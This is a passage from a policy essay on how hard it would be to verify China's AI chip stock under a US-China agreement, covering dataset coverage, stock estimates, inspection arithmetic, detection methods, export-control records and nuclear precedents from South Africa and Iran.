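The comparison with the United States is rough because Pilz and his colleagues found a reliable national total only for China. They judged American coverage from estimates of how many chips manufacturers had sold and how many the largest companies owned. The company figures suggest that the dataset covers American companies much better than Chinese ones. It contains about 330,000 of the 1.6 to 1.9 million chips that public sources attribute to six large American companies, or roughly a fifth, compared with about 8,000 of 540,000 for ByteDance and Tencent, or 1.5%.

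The difference is just as clear for chip models. The researchers traced between 20% and 37% of all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had produced, but only about 2% of the chips it designed for the Chinese market. Their more detailed count is even lower, with none of the million or so H20s and only about 2,000 of at least 200,000 A800s and H800s. They did not know whether the 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns were all in one place, so they left them out.

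Coverage is up to 20% for China's computing power but much lower for its chips. This can happen because a Chinese system announced without its chip type counts fully towards coverage of computing power but not towards coverage of chips. Some computing zones also publish one total for several data centres. Chinese and American owners could therefore have similar coverage of computing power but very different coverage of chips, as we would expect if Chinese owners publish performance but hide their suppliers.

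However, most of these chips were legal when Nvidia sold them, so fear of sanctions is not the obvious reason for silence about them. The large internet companies that bought them have little reason to describe individual clusters. American companies in the same position are also hard to trace. The dataset includes less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, about 5% of the H100s that Google bought in 2024, and none of Amazon's or Apple's chips. Meta and Microsoft account for about four-fifths of the American chips in the dataset. The 2% figure shows that equal coverage of computing power can hide a large difference in what is known about hardware, but not how much of that difference the controls caused.

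Coverage also depends on how hard people look. The researchers included Chinese speakers in the search and used a separate, undisclosed method for China. If finding the same share of computing power took more work in China than elsewhere, Chinese owners were less open than others. Nobody recorded how much effort it took to find each system, so it is impossible to check this from the published data.

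IDC's totals may also omit the most secret systems. A hidden data centre would then be missing from both the dataset and the national total, so coverage would look steady however much secrecy increased. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 159,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2024 to IDC's total would reduce coverage that year from 20% to about 16%, and adding its high estimate of 419,000 would reduce it to 13%. Omitted smuggled chips therefore probably don't overturn the result for 2024, although they could make the jump from 2023 look larger than it was.

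The dataset also has good coverage of the systems that matter most for AI. It contains a plausible match for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese training runs, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. Some of these matches are unconfirmed, and others come from the developer's own paper on the model, so this coverage depends on developers continuing to describe their hardware. The data end in March 2025, more than a year before DeepSeek published V4 without naming the training chip.

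## What a verified agreement would need to know about chips

The United States and China have no agreement that would require a count of AI chips. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

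Researchers have designed much stricter agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the training of AI models. Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking how they were used, so a large hidden stock of chips could defeat the agreement.

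### How inspectors would check an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two governments that distrust each other might verify such an agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

Each government's baseline declaration goes into a registry of chips and their locations, which owners update whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors then visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. If a government might move chips between visits, cameras and guards at the exits can monitor the chips continuously. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also proposes registering chip factories and some of their equipment, so that inspectors could look for production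 lines making unregistered chips.

Counting chips is not enough if the agreement allows some uses and bans others. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that each data centre keep a log of the jobs it runs. To check the log, inspectors would re-run a sample of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner would then have to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a banned training run. A cruder option is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions but can't usefully contribute to a large training run.

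Most verification technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, agrees that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The count of chips would matter even more under such a treaty, because inspectors would have no other way to tell permitted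 work from banned work.

### Why inspections can't show that a declaration is complete

A declaration has to be correct, meaning that the declared chips exist and are where the owner says they are, and also complete, meaning that the owner has left none out.

Random inspections are very good at testing correctness. Suppose inspectors check a share p of the declared chips and n of the declared entries are false. The chance that they find at least one false entry is

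1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for testing newly made chips for tampering. If inspectors check one chip in 1,000 and 1,000 entries are false, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 5,000 are false, the chance is over 99%. But inspectors can't sample chips that nobody declared, so p is zero for those chips and the chance of finding any is zero, however many there are.

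Inspectors can do a little better than this at declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that AI data centres have no hidden rooms. This can show that a building's inventory is complete, but it doesn't help find undeclared buildings. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where they regularly visited declared sites before the 1991 Gulf War while the government ran a large undeclared enrichment programme.

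Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies own most of the world's AI chips and already keep records for export control. They accept that it would be hard to prove that a government has no secret data centres, and that governments could press companies to falsify records. But they think the computing power left unaccounted for would be small, comparable to that in consumer chips.

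This is more convincing for the world than for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so a census that missed all of them could still be 97% complete. The same chips make up about a third of China's computing power. In an agreement between two countries, a gap of that size in one country's declaration would be very serious.

### Adding up the stock

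If inspectors can't find undeclared chips by visiting declared sites, they can instead estimate how many chips a country should have and compare the result with its declaration. The calculation is simple bookkeeping:

stock = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output − retirements

The table below applies it to China at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The figures for smuggled chips are Epoch AI's. The low figure for domestic output is the most Huawei could have made in 2025, according to Jeffrey Kessler, and the high one is the output if Huawei used all the dies it reportedly got from TSMC. The figures for legal imports and retirements are illustrative. The middle figures for legal imports and domestic output add up to the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's comparison implies.

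| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 600,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Domestic output | 160,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| Retirements | 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Stock | 950,000 | 1,810,000 | 3,200,000 |

The lowest and highest totals are unlikely, because every error would have to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. A standard approximation is to square the error in each term, add the squares and take the square root:

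error in stock = √(import error² + smuggling error² + domestic error² + retirement error²)

This gives a range of roughly 1.3 million to 2.8 million, which is only a rough guide because the underlying ranges are lopsided. The number of smuggled chips adds the most uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would shrink the range by more than half, to a width of about 680,000, while exact figures from Nvidia for its lawful sales to China would shrink it by only about 15,000.

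The errors are not fully independent either. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei through another company could count as domestic output or as smuggled goods. An analyst can count them as either, but counting them as both would inflate the total. A licensed chip that its first buyer quietly resells could also be counted twice.

Falsely reporting chips as retired would be an easy way to cheat. An owner could report that 20,000 old chips had failed, remove them from the registry and keep using them elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, at least if the chips contain the security hardware they propose.

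The sum also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An agreement would have to specify whether the host country or the customer declares them. If the host country hasn't signed, they may go undeclared.

Estimating China's chip stock from use would be a helpful check on estimates from supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of the stock an unanswered question and tries both methods. It counts every chip China could have obtained, and it works out how many China would need to train and run its known models. The second method doesn't require guessing how many chips were smuggled. But it only detects chips whose work is visible, so it would miss a secret training project that didn't release its model.

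If China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents, outsiders would have no grounds for calling the figure false, because it is well within the estimated range. The declaration might be complete, or it might omit more than a million.

### What 33,000 missing chips could do

Whether an error of this size matters depends on how many chips it takes to break the agreement. Five percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is 33,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 2% of the middle figure for China's whole stock.

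An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations:

33,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.32 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.32 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 7.6 million seconds, or about 88 days

Epoch AI defines its unit by 8-bit operations. Using 16-bit operations instead would hardly change the result, because Nvidia's recent data-centre chips do about half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8.

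Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Before that, a run of this size might have seemed too small to worry about. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so American commercial secrecy had also hidden information that the designers of an agreement needed.

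McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could exclude capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. Even that might not cover every leading Chinese model, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in its main training run, by the standard estimate. The next table shows how long hidden chip stocks of different sizes would take to reach each threshold.

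| Hidden H100-equivalents | Days to 10²⁵ operations | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 14,500 (5% of Epoch AI's low estimate) | 20 | 200 |
| 33,000 (5% of its median) | 9 | 88 |
| 80,000 (5% of its high estimate) | 4 | 36 |

These times assume that all the chips work and have fast network connections and enough power. If a tenth of the 33,000 were broken at any given time, the larger run would take 97 days. Power would be a bigger practical problem, because that many H100s need about 40 megawatts.

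Networking is harder to judge. Scher and Thiergart think a government could divide a run among many sites of around 5,000 chips each. As an example, they say this could raise the cost by 30%, which a determined state could easily afford. If the extra cost were all for chip time, the run would take 114 days. But smuggled chips come in several models, and mixing them in one run would waste some of their computing power.

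The example also assumes that a single organisation controls the chips, but the real smuggled stock belongs to many buyers, some of whom own only a few servers and would object to losing them. A government that wanted 33,000 chips for a secret project might find it easier to divert them from a Chinese factory or a state-owned data centre before making its declaration. The project would also need skilled staff, training data and good methods, and its researchers would use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run.

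Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models. In a LessWrong discussion (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more computation. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, as Nesov supposed, the hidden chips would need about nine months to match it with the same methods. Nesov thought methods had since improved by a factor of about three, which would bring the time back to three months.

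With such improvements, an agreement must account for more of the stock every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 33,000 chips now would take 11,000 in a year and fewer than 4,000 in two. Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so it may be enough to control the largest projects. This is reasonable if the agreement lets declared projects keep advancing, but less reassuring under a pause, when a hidden project can catch up because the compliant side has stopped.

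Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by making a banned run take over 100 times as long. To slow the 88-day run that much, inspectors would have to leave no more than 330 chips unaccounted for. No estimate of China's stock is nearly that precise. Scher and Thiergart add that weaker measures would still be useful, especially in combination.

Checks on declared chips could leave a gap too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their chip time for auditors, by user, type of chip and purpose. It argues that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with 550,000 H100-equivalents, that would be about another 33,000.

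Hidden chips may not be the main danger to an agreement. Dean and Larsen also helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. But the two risks are linked, because if neither government can tell whether the other has tens of thousands of hidden chips, both have a reason to abandon the deal early.

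### Ways to find undeclared chips

Inspectors and intelligence agencies could look for the chips, the buildings that house them or the people who work with them. Smuggling, Chinese chip production and the closure of Chinese records weaken these methods to different degrees.

| Method | Effect of smuggling | Effect of domestic production | Effect of closed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Little | Little | Fewer leads on where to look |
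| Supply records | Severe | Severe, unless Chinese factories admit inspectors | Harder to identify buyers |
| Whistleblowers | Mixed | Little | Harder to confirm their claims |
| Location checks by the chip | Severe for chips already in China | Severe, unless Chinese designers take part | Little |

Secrecy about who owns chips does little to hinder detecting them by their power use and heat. A smuggled chip uses as much electricity as a legal one, and a satellite can photograph a building in infrared without anyone's permission. A less efficient Chinese chip would be slightly easier to detect because it would use more power for the same work.

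The method's own limits are the bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think searching for data centres may work if the target has more than 50,000 chips, but not if a government splits its chips among many sites. The 33,000 chips in the example could go into seven sites of about 5,000 chips each. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most had nothing to do with AI. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so newer hidden chips would need less power for the same work.

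Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. An analyst who finds a suspicious building therefore also needs evidence of who owns it and what it is for. Such evidence used to be easy to find in Chinese company registers and procurement notices.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip before it reached a data centre. This is probably the best way to control future production, provided every relevant factory takes part.

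Nvidia's records would be much less useful for tracing chips that smugglers have already brought into China. An inspector could use them to identify an intermediary in Southeast Asia, but might not be able to trace the chips any further. The records could still show how many chips had gone missing and perhaps give their serial numbers, but not where the chips were now. To find them, an inspector would have to learn who owned the next company in the chain, which is harder now that foreigners have lost access to many Chinese registers.

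American export records contain nothing about chips that Chinese companies design and Chinese factories make. To count these chips, inspectors would need to know how many silicon wafers a factory had processed and what share of the dies had failed. A factory could hide working chips by overstating its failure rate. For example, if it made a million dies and 70% worked but it reported 65%, it could hide 50,000 chips.

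Other suppliers might help fill these gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers of these components could reveal an undeclared site. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but Ansari notes that they cover one provider at a time and miss the chips an organisation runs for itself.

**Whistleblowers.** Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well for many kinds of claim. Smuggling may make whistleblowing more likely, because it involves brokers, shippers and technicians who have no particular loyalty to the government. Chinese dealers have talked to reporters fairly freely about their sales. They might become much more careful if the government took over their chips for a secret project, and China's wider anti-espionage law already gives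 people a reason not to pass documents to foreigners.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies could also watch leading AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour. A secret project needs such people wherever its chips come from. Any human source can be wrong or dishonest, and the closed databases make their accounts harder to check.

**Location checks by the chip.** A chip with a secret digital key can sign its replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. For example, if a reply arrives through optical fibre a thousandth of a second after the server sends its message, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometres away. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest among American policymakers in using such checks to catch smugglers.

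This would help with new chips, but an owner can keep an undeclared one disconnected. If a registered chip stopped responding, that might show it was missing, but not where it was. The key must also stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could make another device respond as if it were the chip. The H100 has a key of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a powerful government. They think a more secure design would take at least two years. Engineers could fit a separate security device to existing chips sooner, but they would first have to find each chip and get physical access to it.

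Chinese-made chips would need the same features, and China would have to trust that they contained no hidden American controls. As one solution, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed.

### What a TOP500 entry could have added

If China had kept submitting its national supercomputers to the TOP500, inspectors would have a better starting point for checking what the supercomputing centres declared. Ordinary entries would probably have shown where OceanLight is, whether the Tianhe machine in Tianjin is the one outsiders had placed in Guangzhou, and who made the accelerators in CNIS. They would also have given dated figures that a centre could not easily contradict later.

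The entries would have revealed little about AI chip production. LineShine's processors are not AI chips, and its entry doesn't identify the factory that made them. CNIS is more relevant because it has accelerators, but it amounts to just over 1% of the middle estimate of China's stock.

No TOP500 entry could have filled the larger gaps. The list doesn't include serial numbers or purchase dates, so it can't show whether a chip was legal, and it doesn't cover chips in storage. Participation is voluntary, so the list can't show that a country has declared everything. Above all, American and Chinese AI companies rarely take part. A working cluster of 33,000 H100s could probably score well over one exaflop on Linpack, enough for the top five in June 2026, but its absence from the list would not have looked suspicious.

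## Whether controls can buy back the openness they cost

Daley's version of Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that American export investigators could use a Chinese declaration of AI chips as a target list. Export controls therefore make an honest declaration risky for China, and the risk grows as enforcement improves.

Former US officials have given Beijing reason to worry. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they think even talks about AI safety offer Washington "valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities". A chip declaration would give Washington far more insight than such talks.

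Supporters of the controls can reply that enforcement produces records inspectors could use later. Controls also leave fewer chips in China to count, and the United States could offer to ease them in return for openness.

### Records that enforcement creates

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten ways to check that exported chips are where they should be and that buyers are who they claim to be. They think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put each into practice within about a year. They mainly want to help enforce the controls, but add that this work "provides an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements".

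The table shows seven of the ten. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Possible use in a US-China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | A trail for lawful chips, often only as far as the first foreign buyer |
| Customer checks before a sale | Medium | Names of buyers and of the companies behind them |
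| On-site inspections | High | A count at declared sites, if China admits inspectors |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Cheaper repeat checks at declared sites |
| Random return requests | High | An estimate of how many exported chips are missing |
| Location checks by the chip | High | Warning that a registered chip has moved |
| Audits of cloud providers | Medium | A measure of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad |

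Random return requests could be the best way to measure smuggling. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips, pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner whose chip was secretly in China would struggle to meet the deadline.

Suppose the registry listed 500,000 chips in Southeast Asia and BIS asked for 1,000 of them. If a share f of all the chips were missing, the chance that all 1,000 would come back is

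(1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once f exceeds about 0.3%. If every requested chip came back, officials could be fairly confident that no more than about 1,500 were missing. If 30 didn't come back, their best estimate would be 15,000 missing. The burden on owners would be light, because data centres replace broken chips all the time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year, more than twice the share BIS would request.

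China would not have to agree to any of this, since the chips are supposed to be in other countries. That makes a registry the most convincing part of the case that controls can increase openness. Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty in estimates of China's stock, and a registry could put an upper limit on future smuggling through the countries it covered. But BIS has not set one up, and would need help from foreign governments and resellers to do so. A registry would also reveal little about the chips that reached China in 2024 and 2025 unless BIS could reconstruct who had bought them.

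BIS's existing records contain much less information. Licence applications and export filings give quantities and buyers, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these documents record cumulative shipments, not what a data centre holds today. Smugglers can also fool inspectors on site. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

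### Whether a smaller stock is easier to verify

Controls have probably left China with fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have, but that doesn't make the chips easier to count. Suppose that without controls China had lawfully imported 5 million H100-equivalents, and that Nvidia's records were accurate to within 2%. Outsiders would then know the total to within 100,000. With controls, the total is probably below 2 million, yet estimates of smuggled chips alone range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips, which don't appear in American sales records.

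A smaller stock would also leave China with less computing power to use immediately if it left an agreement, so the United States might accept a less precise count.

### Whether China would accept enforcement tools

The Chinese government has already objected to location checks as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, an anti-smuggling proposal that had not yet become law. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

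A buyer may accept such checks as a condition of getting Nvidia's chips, but a company that buys from Huawei has no such reason to accept them. The checks are also one-sided. The main American bill would apply to chips sent "to or within a foreign country", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). Chinese inspectors would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States, which any agreement between the two countries would have to cover.

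Avellar and Grunewald would also have inspectors upload their results to a BIS database, where a discrepancy could prompt an investigation. That makes sense for export enforcement, but a Chinese owner of smuggled chips would fear it. An agreement could probably reuse the techniques, such as random sampling and tamper-resistant cameras, but somebody other than BIS would have to run them, with equipment that both governments had examined. The claim that enforcement would be good practice for an agreement is therefore more persuasive for the technology than for the institutions.

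### Location checks in American law

No American law required location checks as of 5 December 2026, though one may be close. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills. The Chip Security Act is probably among them, because it was one of the three under consideration in November, but Congress had not yet published the final text.

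Even if the bill passes, chips may not have to signal their location. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" of its choice on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrive.

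The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this". Nvidia had already confirmed in December 2025 that it was developing location software, which would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue.

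### South Africa's declaration of 1991

South Africa set a precedent for declaring a stockpile built in secret under sanctions. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, the day President George H. W. Bush lifted most American sanctions. That October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. The inventory included highly enriched uranium, but South Africa did not mention that much of it came from six bombs it had secretly dismantled. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993.

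The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had kept any uranium back. Inspectors reviewed years of operating records from the enrichment plant and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. Their first calculations did not match the declared amount, and reconciling the two took further work. South Africa also let them visit places that were not on its list. By late 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that anything was missing.

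South Africa therefore declared its stock before admitting what it had used the stock for. China could similarly list its chips without explaining how it got each one. But inspectors in South Africa needed the plant's history to check whether the list was complete, and inspectors in China would need purchase records for the same reason.

Chips would be harder to account for than South Africa's bomb uranium. The uranium came from one plant, the government held the records, and the amount going into the plant had to equal the product and waste coming out. China's smuggled chips came through many brokers, and no single set of records covers them.

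South Africa also had much less to lose by being honest, because it had already given up its bombs and the sanctions were ending. Bush lifted them because of progress in dismantling apartheid, not in exchange for the inventory, so the case is weak evidence that sanctions relief can persuade a country to declare what it has.

### Iran's cuts to inspectors' access

Iran provides better evidence that sanctions relief can lead to greater openness, and that the openness may not last. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran got relief from sanctions and accepted much closer monitoring, including of the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

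In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered the government to reduce inspectors' access unless the remaining parties to the deal restored oil and banking relations within two months. They did not, and Iran reduced access in February 2021. Some cameras kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States did not lift them, and in June 2022 Iran removed cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and would need to establish a new baseline.

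Centrifuges are a good comparison for AI chips, since both are manufactured items that are easy to move and hard to find once they leave the factory. But the sanctions on Iran were very different from chip controls, because Iran wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks, and the United States could allow both without supplying centrifuges. If Washington traded chips for Chinese data, it would add to the stock that the agreement was meant to limit.

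Iran had also already admitted inspectors and could threaten to expel them, whereas China has none and can only refuse to let them in. Chip controls are also much less painful for China than oil and banking sanctions were for Iran, so China has less reason to trade openness for relief.

### Amnesty for declared chips

The United States could promise not to punish anyone for chips that China declared by a certain date. This would lower Δp, the disclosure rule's term for the added chance of a sanction, but only for owners who believed the promise.

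Owners would have good reason to doubt a US amnesty. A president can pardon past crimes and tell BIS to leave the owners alone, but the next president could put them on the Entity List without accusing them of a crime. Some owners would need an amnesty from Beijing too, because China has itself restricted imports of Nvidia chips.

Smugglers might also keep importing chips in the hope of a second amnesty. Negotiators could exclude chips made after a cut-off date. Nvidia could use serial numbers to check when a chip was made, but not when it crossed the border.

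An amnesty works best when people think they will otherwise get caught. About 56,000 American taxpayers came forward under a programme for undeclared foreign accounts that ran from 2009 to 2018, while Swiss banks were handing over customers' names. Owners of hidden chips inside China face no comparable risk from Washington. The Chinese government would have to create that risk by punishing owners who left chips off the list.

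### A barrier between inspectors and enforcement agencies

An agreement could give the declaration to a separate inspectorate and forbid it to share anything with BIS. Inspectors would still want BIS's records of licences and missing chips, but asking BIS about a particular serial number would reveal that the chip was in China. BIS would therefore have to hand over all of those records at the start.

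However, governments can break through such barriers or remove them. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq despite their international status. Congress removed a legal barrier in 1942, when it suspended the confidentiality of American census records. The following year, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in Washington. A Chinese official would have to assume that a future Congress could also suspend the confidentiality of a list of chips.

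### Sealed declarations opened in stages

China could also commit itself to a complete list without showing it to anyone. Sébastien Philippe and two colleagues at Princeton University proposed a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear programme in 2019. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. For each chip, the owner would compute

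code = hash(chip's record, secret random number)

The random number is necessary because serial numbers are easy to guess. Without it, an investigator with a list of missing chips could compute the code for each one and look for matches.

China would then hash the codes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single code stood for the whole list. For 1.8 million chips, this takes 21 rounds. China would publish only the final code. To prove later that a chip's record was on the original list, it would reveal the record, the random number and 21 other codes.

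No one can tell from a sealed list whether it is complete, but the owner can't add chips to it afterwards. If intelligence agencies found a suspicious data centre two years later, China would have to open the entries for the chips there or admit that it had left them out.

The trouble starts when inspectors open entries. Checking one chip in 1,000 gives a good chance of finding false entries if there are thousands of them, but the same arithmetic applies to smuggling routes. If a single operation had brought in 5,600 chips, roughly the number in the Li Ming case, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

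1 − 0.999⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.6%

A small sample would therefore contain chips from most of the important routes, and investigators could use their serial numbers to trace the first buyers. Sealing protects the rest of the list, but China would still need to trust the barrier around any entries it opened.

Another risk is that China might not open its list, because the hash code would only stop China from altering it. Iran's recordings were in effect a sealed record that Iran would open in return for relief, and the IAEA never got to use them as intended.

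### Relief in exchange for data

Washington could instead ease the controls gradually, for example by licensing some chips after each successful round of checks. New chips would arrive with known serial numbers and locations, so they would at least be easy to count.

But China seems to have little interest in the chips on offer. The H200 is still the most advanced chip it can buy with a licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a "paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks orders are low because China is trying to build its own chip industry. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also suggest that it would give up little to get more of them.

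Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but Congress may soon block it. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The president would then need Congress's help to trade them for data. Chinese organisations could be removed from the Entity List without Congress's help, but the committee that runs the list must agree unanimously.

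Relief is also easier to withdraw than information. The United States could stop licensing chips after a change of president, as it reimposed sanctions on Iran, but China could not take back what it had disclosed. China would therefore probably want most of the relief before most of the disclosure, and the United States would want the reverse.

### US-China talks as of December 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but nobody has announced a plan to count chips. They held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chip controls were deliberately left out. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not on the agenda. The article also says the two sides had not settled who decides what counts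 as a serious threat for the new incident channel.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

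Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither side could check their promise about military decisions by counting chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
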